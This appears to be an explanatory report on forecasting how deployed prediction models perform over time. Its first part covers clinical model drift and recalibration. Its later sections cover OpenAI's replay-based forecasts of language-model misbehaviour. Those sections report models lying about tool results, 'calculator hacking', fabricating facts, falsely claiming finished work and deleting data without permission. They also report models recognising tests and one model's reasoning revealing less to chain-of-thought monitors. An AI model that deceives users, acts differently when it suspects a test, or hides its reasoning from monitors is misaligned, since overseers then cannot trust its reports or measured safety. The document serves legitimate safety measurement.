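An auditor can also define the target as a causal quantity, meaning what would have happened under a different decision. Feng and colleagues (2023) define precision by what would happen to flagged patients under a particular treatment. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) considers what would have happened if nobody had deployed the system. These targets can differ, because doctors would have treated some patients anyway. The auditor should choose the one that matches the model's original evaluation, or the comparison will be misleading.

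Ansari and colleagues estimate performance without the model's influence from the recorded results:

true precision = recorded precision − (model's effect on the outcome rate) / (share of patients flagged).

In the sepsis example, the model reduced cases from 400 to 250 among 10,000 patients, so its effect was −1.5 percentage points. It flagged 10% of patients. The true precision is therefore 15% + 1.5% / 0.10, or 30%.

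The hospital can't observe the 400 cases that would have occurred, so it has to estimate the model's effect from how many more patients received treatment and how well the treatment works. If it assumed that treatment prevented a third of cases instead of half, it would estimate a precision of 22.5%, and if it assumed two-thirds, it would estimate 45%.

In Ansari and colleagues' simulations, recorded precision was off by about 65% of its true value when the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points. The corrected estimates stayed close to the true value. The method has not yet had a similar test in a working hospital. It applies only when the outcome is yes-or-no, each patient gets one prediction, and the model influences care only through alerts.

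With this remedy, the hospital withholds nothing from patients, but it needs good evidence of the treatment's effect, ideally from a randomised trial. Without a trial, it has to compare treated and untreated patients and assume that it has recorded every important difference between them. If there is no trial and staff treat every flagged patient, the hospital can't make the correction from its data. It can still report recorded precision as a lower limit if the treatment never causes the outcome it is meant to prevent.

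## Estimating the likely change from long clinical records

If someone has measured the same kind of model several times, an auditor can use the differences between past results to estimate how large the next difference is likely to be. This helps because even an auditor who has checked for every kind of change covered so far doesn't know what will change next year. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, because hospitals keep records long enough to provide these repeated measurements.

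### From a series of results to a forecast

Suppose an auditor has k results in a row, A₁ to Aₖ. The typical change from one to the next is

s = √{[(A₂ − A₁)² + … + (Aₖ − Aₖ₋₁)²] / (k − 1)}.

If the results move up and down without a trend, an approximate 95% prediction interval for the next result is Aₖ ± t × s. The value of t comes from Student's t distribution and is close to 1.96 with many past changes, but 3.18 with only three.

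In *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026) divided 25,344 admissions recorded in a Polish intensive care registry between 2010 and 2020 into five equal groups by date. They fitted a model to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on. Its ranking accuracy in the four tests was 0.759, 0.752, 0.781 and 0.795.

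The changes are −0.007, +0.029 and +0.014, which gives an s of 0.019 and a prediction interval of 0.73 to 0.86 for a fifth test. The best single forecast is still 0.795, but an auditor could not promise a result above 0.75.

Part of s (0.019) is due to chance. Each test covered about 5,000 admissions, which gives a standard error of about 0.007, so chance alone would produce a typical change of about 0.010. Real change therefore accounts for √(0.019² − 0.010²), or 0.016. If the next test covered only 500 admissions, its larger chance error would raise the typical change to about 0.027.

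The interval is misleading if the results have a trend, as calibration often does. EuroSCORE's ratio of observed to expected deaths halved between 2001 and 2011, a fall of about 7% a year. Lam, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance*, found a slower decline. They trained a model on a 2016 US health survey to identify people who had lost six or more teeth, then applied it unchanged to later surveys. By 2024 the ratio of observed to expected cases had fallen from 1.01 to 0.79, or about 3% a year. Severe tooth loss had fallen from 20.2% to 16.3% of respondents, but the model still predicted about 20%.

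For a series like that, extending the trend makes more sense than repeating the last figure. Neither method allows for an event unlike any in the series, such as a reorganisation.

### Ten years of surgical predictions

*Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) uses a much longer series, covering 1,739,666 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals from 2013 to 2023. The researchers trained three models on data from 2013 to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The models' inputs followed a risk calculator from the American College of Surgeons and did not include race.

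Davis and colleagues checked the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They left one copy of each model unchanged and recalibrated another whenever a monitoring program detected that this second copy's probabilities had become less reliable for patients as a whole.

Calibration and accuracy worsened in all three unchanged models, most in the readmission model. Accuracy is the share of patients a model classifies correctly after a threshold converts its probabilities into yes-or-no predictions. The readmission threshold was 8.8%. Readmissions fell from 9.3% of operations in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023, so a model that kept predicting the old rate would have put too many patients above the threshold. That would explain why the unchanged model correctly flagged a growing share of readmissions while its accuracy fell.

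The pneumonia model's accuracy also varied with the seasons, even though the month of surgery was one of its inputs. An auditor with quarterly results should compare each winter with the previous winter, because comparing it with autumn could make an ordinary seasonal change look like drift.

### How the gaps between groups changed

In 2013 the models already classified women more accurately than men. Over the next ten years, this gap widened in all three unchanged models. Recalibration affected each model differently.

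| Prediction | Women's lead in accuracy, 2013 | Times recalibrated | Effect of recalibration on the widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 12.5 points | 2 | Reduced it |
| Readmission | 9.6 points | 6 | Almost removed it |
| Pneumonia | 9.0 points | 4 | None detected |

At the start, the models caught a smaller share of cases among women than among men, by 18 percentage points for pneumonia and 14 for readmissions. An auditor who compared only accuracy would have missed this gap, because the models were more accurate for women. Women had fewer complications than men, so fewer of them were above the threshold, which was the same for both sexes. When a complication is rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on how many healthy patients the model correctly clears.

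The calibration gap between women and men instead narrowed in the unchanged death and pneumonia models. In the pneumonia model, it narrowed because calibration worsened for men and stayed about the same for women.

Recalibration then reversed the narrowing of the calibration gap between the sexes. About 91% of the operations were on men, so an adjustment that suited the whole population mostly suited men. In later years, the recalibrated pneumonia model had a wider gap than the unchanged one, although its probabilities were better overall.

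Calibration gaps between Black and White patients stayed mostly stable, with or without recalibration, but widened in 2023 for pneumonia and readmission. The racial gap in accuracy grew only for pneumonia, because accuracy fell faster for Black patients. Recalibration improved accuracy for both groups but did not close that gap. The study had too few patients of other races to analyse them separately.

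Davis and colleagues call their study exploratory. They tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter threshold than usual (p < 0.01). Their results are strong evidence that one year's gap can be a poor forecast of the gap ten years later. The results are less useful for forecasting next year's gap, because the paper reports trends over the decade, not the typical year-to-year change. A hospital can calculate that change from its own quarterly results with the formula above.

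### Models tested unchanged on later cases

Many studies test a model only once on later cases, so each gives one change instead of a series. Three such studies from 2026 cover very different tasks. In *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients*, Zhan, Yang and Wang (2026) predicted which patients would be very thirsty after surgery. In *Predicting completion and early dropout in routine-care internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy*, Sapkota, Dear and colleagues (2026) predicted who would finish a five-lesson online course and who would stop after one lesson or none. In *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center*, Al-Shakhshir, Kier and colleagues (2026) predicted which callers to a US hospital system would hang up before anyone answered.

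The table compares these with the Polish registry and the tooth-loss survey. The calibration slope in the last column shows whether predictions are spread out by the right amount. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

| Prediction and source | Training period | Test period | Cases tested | Ranking accuracy | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care (Liberski and colleagues) | Sept 2010 to Nov 2016 | Nov 2016 to Jan 2020 | 5,069 | 0.795 (0.781 in the previous test) | Predicted 44.4%, observed 40.5% |
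| Severe tooth loss (Lam and colleagues) | 2016 | 2018 to 2024 | Part of a total of 2,176,039 | 0.864, then 0.850 in 2024 | Observed/expected 1.01, then 0.79 in 2024 |
| Thirst after surgery (Zhan and colleagues) | Jan 2023 to Mar 2024 | Apr to Aug 2024 | 152 | 0.905, then 0.881 | Slope 1.05, then 0.58 |
| Finishing online therapy (Sapkota and colleagues) | 2013 to 2021 | 2022 to 2024 | 2,547 | 0.624, then 0.643 | Slope 1.06; predicted 66.9%, observed 62.4% |
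| Leaving online therapy early (Sapkota and colleagues) | 2013 to 2021 | 2022 to 2024 | 2,547 | 0.643, then 0.601 | Slope 0.60; predicted 5.9%, observed 6.9% |
| Hanging up, without live queue data (Al-Shakhshir and colleagues) | Jan to Apr 2023 | Jan to May 2024 | 300,060 | 0.32 to 0.38 in the test | Observed rate fell from 8.7% to 2.8% |

In the Polish registry, the model continued to perform well even though many of the associations behind it changed. Liberski and colleagues tested 48 patient characteristics and found that the association with death had changed for 22 of them. Patients with cancer, for example, had about the same odds of dying as other patients in the first period but about half the odds in the last. Much of this came from changes in which patients were in the registry. The number of intensive care units contributing patients fell from 29 to 15, and only six of the 22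 changes remained significant after the researchers adjusted for the units and for patients' other characteristics.

The calibration slope stayed between 0.99 and 1.19 in all four tests, so the model's main error in the last period was to predict too many deaths overall. However, Liberski and colleagues refitted the model with newer data before each test, which makes their results weaker evidence about a model that a hospital had left unchanged since 2012.

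The thirst model's calibration failed within five months. Its calibration slope and intercept imply that patients it gave a 50% risk had an actual risk of about 23%, and those it gave a 90% risk had an actual risk of about 51%. At the study's threshold, it flagged 32 of the 75 patients who did not become very thirsty. Neither the share of thirsty patients nor any of the model's six inputs had changed significantly, so monitoring only those would probably have raised no concern. But with only 152 patients, the tests could have missed moderate changes, and they compared the inputs one at a time.

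The two therapy models used the same inputs from the same service, but only the model predicting completion kept its ranking accuracy and its slope. The early-dropout model's squared error was no lower than if it had given everyone the average risk of 6.9%. Its ranking accuracy may have fallen by chance, because only about 176 people in the test period left early. Even so, a good result for one outcome would have been poor grounds for relying on a model of the other.

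### How a reorganisation reversed a ranking

A ranking accuracy below 0.5 is worse than guessing, and the call centre's figures show how a model can score that low. In early 2023, 13.9% of callers to the women's imaging queue hung up, compared with 1.6% in each of the next two largest queues. The hospital system then merged other queues, trained staff to cover for each other and changed its procedures. By early 2024, the rate was 0.5% in women's imaging and 4.9% and 4.3% in the other two queues.

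A model that had learned from the early data would still rank women's imaging as the riskiest of the three queues, although it had become the safest. A simple rule that gives women's imaging calls a high risk and calls to the other two queues a low one would have had a ranking accuracy of about 0.32 on those queues in 2024, close to what the real models achieved.

Adding live data, such as recent waiting times and the number of staff on duty, helped but did not guarantee a good result. When Al-Shakhshir and colleagues added it, one model trained on the early data reached 0.715 in 2024, but another reached only 0.549.

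### Whether ranking lasts longer than calibration

Most of the results in the table fit the common view that calibration fails before ranking does. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)*, which tested a model on more recent patients, also fits this view. Ranking accuracy was 0.793 and the slope was 0.99, but the patients' odds of the outcome were about 33% higher than predicted.

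Better treatment that lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion makes the predicted probabilities wrong but leaves the ranking intact. A change can damage the ranking only if it affects some people more than others.

Changes of that kind are common enough to make the pattern unreliable. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) trained models on intensive care patients from 2008–2010 and tested them on patients from 2017–2019. For sepsis, the old model's ranking accuracy was 0.090 lower than a model trained on the newer patients. Predictions of death worsened much less. The researchers estimated that, among 100 patients of whom 11 developed sepsis, the old model would miss one more case than when it was new.

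Ranking and calibration can also fail together. In *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Prediction Model for Illness Uncertainty*, the ranking accuracy of a model for cancer patients fell from 0.724 on held-back patients from the training period to 0.663 on later patients. The model also underestimated the risk of many later patients. The paper reports 0.763 on the training data, but models usually do better on data they have already seen, so 0.724 is the fairer baseline.

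The largest counterexample concerns heart disease and stroke. In *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data*, Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues (2022) used the records of 1.1 million people in England to train models on patients from 2000 or earlier and test them on patients from each year up to 2010. Ranking accuracy declined as the gap between the training and test records grew, although the population stability index stayed below 0.1 for nearly every input. Calibration was worst for heart failure, the condition whose incidence had changed most.

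Li and colleagues then retrained the models every year. This kept ranking accuracy within about 2% from year to year but made almost no difference to calibration. The models predicted risk over five years, so the researchers left a five-year gap between the training patients and the test patients to allow outcomes to appear. As a result, even a newly trained model reflected an old incidence rate.

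Ranking accuracy can fall even if a model hasn't become worse. If a hospital starts to treat only high-risk patients, they will be harder to rank by risk, and ranking accuracy can fall while every probability remains correct. Guo and colleagues' comparison with a newly trained model helps tell these cases apart, because a more uniform group of patients would be harder for the new model to rank too.

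Small studies often can't show which measure failed. *Incremental Predictive Value of Post-Baseline Surgery and the Impact of Temporal Coding* tested a model that predicted death from a heart infection on 123 later patients. The interval for the model's ranking accuracy ran from 0.62 to 0.84. Deaths were 1.27 times the predicted number, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.88, so the model could have been well calibrated or could have missed almost half of the risk.

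A model's ranking will therefore probably hold up longer than its calibration when the main change is in how common the outcome is. This is much less likely after an organisation rearranges its work or an input starts to mean something different.

### When recalibration is enough

Recalibration works best when the predictions are wrong by a similar amount for everyone. Davis and colleagues' procedure could leave a model unchanged, shift every prediction by a constant on the log-odds scale, combine that shift with stretching or compressing the predictions, or fit a flexible curve. It selected the smallest change that the data supported, which reduces the risk of fitting noise.

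The number of outcomes limits how small a drift a hospital can detect. For a rare outcome, the standard error of the observed-to-expected ratio, as a share of the ratio, is about 1/√(number of observed outcomes). With 100 deaths, the 95% interval extends roughly 20% either side of the estimate. To distinguish a 7% drift from chance, a hospital would need about 800 deaths. Most hospitals would have to pool data across several years or with other hospitals, and pooling across years means basing the correction on older data.

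Regular recalibration prevents errors from accumulating. If a model starts out correct and the true risk falls by 7% a year, its predictions will be about twice the true rate after ten years. If the hospital recalibrates the model every year on the previous year's outcomes, the predictions will be only about 7 or 8% too high. The remaining error comes from the one-year delay, so it will be larger if outcomes take longer to observe.

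Retraining could have fixed the call centre's model, but a constant shift could not, because the order of the queues had changed. A model trained on calls from May to August 2023, after the changes had begun, had a ranking accuracy of 0.767 in 2024.

Guo and colleagues tried several training methods meant to help a model cope with future changes, and none was consistently better than ordinary training on the same years. Adding more recent data helped more, raising ranking accuracy by up to 0.049.

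### Evidence from systems in use and what gets published

Most of these researchers built a model and tested it on stored records, so nobody had relied on its predictions. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) studied four AI systems that clinicians at a large Russian healthcare organisation were using. The organisation did not change the models or their thresholds during the study. Calibration drifted in all four, often before any detectable fall in ranking accuracy. The decline was more strongly associated with missing and delayed data, which can be signs of a problem in the data feed, than with changes in the patients.

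This is more direct evidence about deployed systems than the studies of stored records, but it has two weaknesses. Clinicians could act on the predictions, so some of the apparent drift may come from treatment that prevented the predicted outcome. Kopanitsa also left out systems that had been retrained or given new thresholds, and operators may have made those changes because the systems were failing.

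Other monitoring results are scarce. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, a 2025 review, cites a finding that only about 9% of healthcare AI models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration had plans for surveillance after deployment. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, another 2025 review, found that few studies followed a model for more than 12 months. In the studies that did, loss of calibration over 12 to 36 months appeared common, though one reported stable calibration slopes for about three years.

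The comparison between ranking and calibration also depends on the minority of studies that report both. *Discordance between reported discrimination and translational-readiness evidence in AI-based ASCVD prediction*, a 2026 review of models that predict heart disease and stroke, found that calibration results and tests on outside data were often missing.

Selective publication could bias the evidence in either direction. Researchers who present a new model have a reason to publish a later test that went well, while those who study drift have a reason to choose a model that failed. Hospitals may also withdraw the worst models before anyone has collected a long series of results. The published changes therefore show roughly what can happen, but not how often it does. A hospital with even four or five yearly results for its own model should base its forecast mainly on those, including the bad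 years, and expect a wide interval.

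## Forecasting a new language model from its predecessor's traffic

A hospital can forecast its model's next result from several years of earlier ones, but a developer about to release a new language model only has usage records from the model it is replacing. OpenAI has tried to solve this problem by running old conversations through the new model before release and counting how often it misbehaves. The company then compared those forecasts with the model's behaviour in real use, which directly tests whether one period's records can predict behaviour in the next.

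### How to score an audit as a forecast

To score an audit as a forecast, the auditor predicts a rate, measures it later with the same definitions and tools, and compares the prediction's error with the error from assuming no change. This comparison is needed because any forecast based on recent data will look accurate if little has changed.

For rare events, it makes sense to express the error as a factor:

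error = the larger of (forecast / actual rate) and (actual rate / forecast).

If an auditor forecasts 10 cases per 100,000 replies and 15 occur, the forecast is off by a factor of 1.5, where 1 would be perfect. If last period's rate was 12, forecasting no change would have been off by a factor of only 1.25, so the employer would have done better to reuse the old figure.

Statistical tests usually need a different score. If K of N replies contain the misbehaviour, a forecast p has a log score of

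−[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N.

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the rate they believe. Being off by a given factor raises the score more in a common category than in a rare one, so a few common categories can largely determine the average.

### How deployment simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's method. It has five steps:

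1. Draw a random sample of users' messages to the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message. This part is called the prefix.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model.

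The grader is a language model, GPT-5 Thinking. The simulation stops after one reply, so it can't show how users would respond to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others concern deception, such as lying about what a tool returned.

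The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and all use through the API. A company that uses GPT-5.4 through the API in its own product therefore can't treat these rates as forecasts for that product. The check after release covered only two weeks, from 12 to 26 March 2026, so it is weak evidence for anyone who relies on the rates for a year.

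### Results against the no-change forecast

The table shows six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies. The no-change forecast is GPT-5.2's actual rate.

| Misbehaviour | No-change forecast | Simulation forecast | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 | Closer forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Simulation |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | Simulation |
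| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | Simulation |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | No-change |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | No-change |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | No-change |

The simulation had the better log score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The published rates give a median error of about 1.5 for both methods.

The average doesn't show that the simulation is worse than assuming no change, because it depends mostly on the simulation's large gain for lying about tools and large losses for fabricated facts and calculator hacking. Without calculator hacking, the two methods would have performed almost equally.

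The simulation beat the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Williams and colleagues suggest that their simulation has a fixed bias, which matters most when the true rate has barely changed.

However, nobody knows before release which rates will change. Choosing the categories that did change also guarantees that the no-change forecast misses each by a factor of at least 1.5. Someone deciding whether to release the model could look only at the categories where the simulation forecast a large change. Based on the published rates, the simulation's forecast differed from GPT-5.2's rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories. In four of those, it was closer to the actual rate than the no-change forecast was.

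### The correlation and the direction of change

Across 60 forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecast and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change forecast.

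The simulation is more useful for predicting whether a rate will rise or fall, which a no-change forecast can't do. The researchers compared it with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Of 13 changes in disallowed content by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts for seven (54%). With the other kinds of misbehaviour included, the simulation was right in 84% of cases.

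Nine of the 13 changes concern GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which the researchers analysed retrospectively. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concern extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so they predicted no change and were counted as wrong each time. Without extremism, the simulation's lead is much smaller, at nine correct out of ten against seven for the hard prompts.

The shorter accounts could easily lead readers to overrate the method. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares the method with the alternatives only for categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% and 54% figures but not the comparison with the no-change forecast.

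### Updates to the forecasts

The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when people had already been using the model for weeks. According to Williams and colleagues, nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so the new forecasts were still blind to the results.

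After seeing the outcomes, the team found that they had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look much worse than it was. They also found an error in how they had estimated rates from the hard prompts.

| Version | Categories where simulation beat no-change | p-value against no-change | p-value against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
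| Registered before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised after release | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing outcomes | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The copying mistake explains the whole difference between 0.20 and 0.66. The pre-release forecasts, which are closest to what a decision-maker would have had, were not significantly better than either alternative.

The researchers forecast only their own employer's models. They did publish the failed comparison and the corrections that weakened it, which makes the results more credible. But outside researchers can't repeat the main test, because the conversations are private.

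### The largest miss

In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched the web. OpenAI's simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

The no-change forecast of 11.0 was also too low, but only by a factor of 3.2. The simulation predicted that the problem would shrink by about 85%, but it more than tripled.

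Chance can't explain an error this large. If the researchers replayed about 200,000 conversations, the forecast was based on roughly three cases, while the actual rate would have produced about 70.

The simulation had been more useful when the behaviour was new. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found in retrospect that an automated search of simulated replies would have revealed it before release. For GPT-5.4, a search of real conversations found no new kind of misalignment. The researchers conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies, assuming their search would notice anything that appeared at least ten times. They base that assumption on their search's detection of one fairly common behaviour. Detecting much rarer failures requires other methods.

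### Errors from the replay and from changed conversations

A forecast can fail because the replay differs from real use or because people talk to the new model about different things. To separate these causes, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. Then

forecast / actual rate = (forecast / own-traffic replay) × (own-traffic replay / actual rate).

The first ratio compares two sets of conversations in the same replay environment, so it measures the effect of changed conversations. The second compares replayed and real replies to the same kind of traffic, so it measures the effect of the replay environment. Ötles and colleagues used the same logic in the Michigan infection study.

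Suppose the forecast is 10 per 100,000, replaying the new model's own traffic gives 20, and the actual rate is 16. The change in conversations made the forecast too low by a factor of 2, and the replay made it too high by a factor of 1.25. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.6.

For GPT-5.4, the replay environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5. The researchers think the main fault was that they didn't generate replies with the same software that serves ChatGPT, and they have since fixed this.

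A developer can measure the replay error before release, by replaying the old model on its own conversations and comparing the result with its known rates. It can also use that comparison to correct the forecast:

corrected forecast = old model's actual rate × (new model's simulated rate / old model's simulated rate).

For harassment, the simulation gave a rate of 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2, below the actual rate of 56.0. It gave 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Correcting for the GPT-5.2 error raises that forecast to 36.5 × 56.0 / 37.6, or 54.4, which is much closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate of 63.4.

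The correction lowers the median error from about 1.5 to 1.25 across the nine disallowed-content categories with published figures, compared with 1.4 for a forecast of no change. This is promising, but a test on nine categories whose outcomes are already known can't establish that the correction works. The correction also assumes that the replay distorts both models' rates equally, which may be false if the new model uses its tools differently.

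### Changes within one release

Conversations can change without a new release. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates and found that, for the median category, misbehaviour varied more within a release than between consecutive releases. The reverse was true for the categories that varied most. OpenAI also changed its instructions to the models during these periods, which may explain some of the weekly variation.

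Chance may account for much of the rest. If the weekly figures came from the study's roughly 200,000 conversations per release, a week of GPT-5.2 traffic would contain about 27,000. A misbehaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would then appear about three times a week, and one or two more or fewer cases would change the weekly rate considerably. Rates for a whole release combine several weeks of traffic, so they vary less by chance.

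If the weekly changes are real, recent conversations should give better forecasts than older ones. The researchers sampled from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but now suspect the latest traffic alone would have been better. A developer would have to weigh this benefit against the larger sampling error of a smaller sample.

### Whether models recognise the replay as a test

A forecast from a test is misleading if the model behaves better because it recognises the test. Williams and colleagues checked whether GPT-5.2 did this by replaying it on its own conversations. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each conversation and judged whether it came from real use or a test. Other monitors searched the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) for signs that it suspected a test or was thinking about how someone would grade or oversee it.

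| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Standard evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The standard evaluations were easy to recognise from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. The few real conversations that the judge mistook for tests often involved schoolwork or users trying out the model.

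The simulated rates are slightly lower than the real ones. A commenter on a forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that, in replays without simulated tools, the difference arises because tool errors make models suspicious.

These results are good evidence that real prefixes make a test harder to recognise. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations that contained its own earlier replies. A new model has to continue conversations that contain another model's replies, and a sudden difference in style could make the test easier to recognise.

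### Simulating coding agents

Coding agents are harder to simulate because they edit files, run programs and contact other services. The developer can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, since it might do the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate each tool's responses. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

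The team tested the simulator's realism by showing a judging model a real and a simulated ending to the same task and asking it to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it. Random guessing would give 50%. The team had improved the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, but a stronger judge might still notice differences.

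Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks also produced rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones. This is evidence that the simulation is realistic, but the researchers did not report how closely the forecasts for GPT-5.4's successor, GPT-5.5, matched that model's later behaviour.

### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has since published forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) calls the method experimental and acknowledges "significant biases" in some estimates. It forecasts that about 56 of every 100,000 replies would break the harassment policy.

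OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) should have been the first chance to check those forecasts, but the company had changed its simulation too much to compare GPT-5.5's actual rates fairly with the old estimates. The card forecasts 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no significant change from GPT-5.5. Most of the apparent fall from 56 must therefore come from a change in how OpenAI measured harassment.

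A developer can avoid this problem by running the old graders alongside the new ones for one more release. OpenAI says it will prioritise making such checks possible.

The July card does report the replay error, which had a median of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment when OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. OpenAI also compares simulations of the old and new models, which removes some of the bias they share. From this comparison, it forecasts a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and a drop of about 30% in false claims to have completed work. OpenAI tested each category at the 10% level without correcting for the number of tests, so one or two of the reported changes could be due to chance.

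For coding tasks within the company, the card forecasts more severe misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw increases "of similar magnitude" in real internal use. This is encouraging, but some of the replayed tasks came from employees' use of an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast did not rely only on its predecessor's traffic.

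OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) applies the method to 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's replays and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the ratio of Astra's count to Sol's is 0.31 to 0.70, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The difference may still overstate Astra's improvement. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. Stated awareness is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but a model can be aware of a test without its reasoning showing it.

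The monitor also relies partly on the models' written reasoning, and the same card reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. If the monitor caught only half as large a share of Astra's severe misbehaviour as of its predecessor's, the two models' true rates would be nearly equal. OpenAI expects many highly destructive actions to be recognisable without the reasoning, so this concern is greater for subtle deception. Checking a sample of both models' actions by hand would help show how much of the measured improvement is due to poorer detection.

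### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's private records, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private conversations. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

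Auditors outside a company usually can't read a model's full reasoning. When the researchers hid it from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. Forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.65, and 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. The forecasts were accurate enough to tell common problems from rare ones, but too imprecise to show whether a rate had doubled.

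The errors were about 37 times larger in six categories related to agents' work, such as lying about tools, than in the others. WildChat contains little agent work, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages. An auditor could use WildChat to compare ordinary chatbots but would need different records for a coding agent.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 judging the replies. The ranking closely matched published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios (rank correlation 0.97 across the 11 models in both). The researchers acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. They got almost the same order when they repeated the comparison with o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. An auditor choosing between companies' models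 should therefore repeat the grading with judges from other developers and have people check a sample.

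## Judging what past use cannot show about a frontier model

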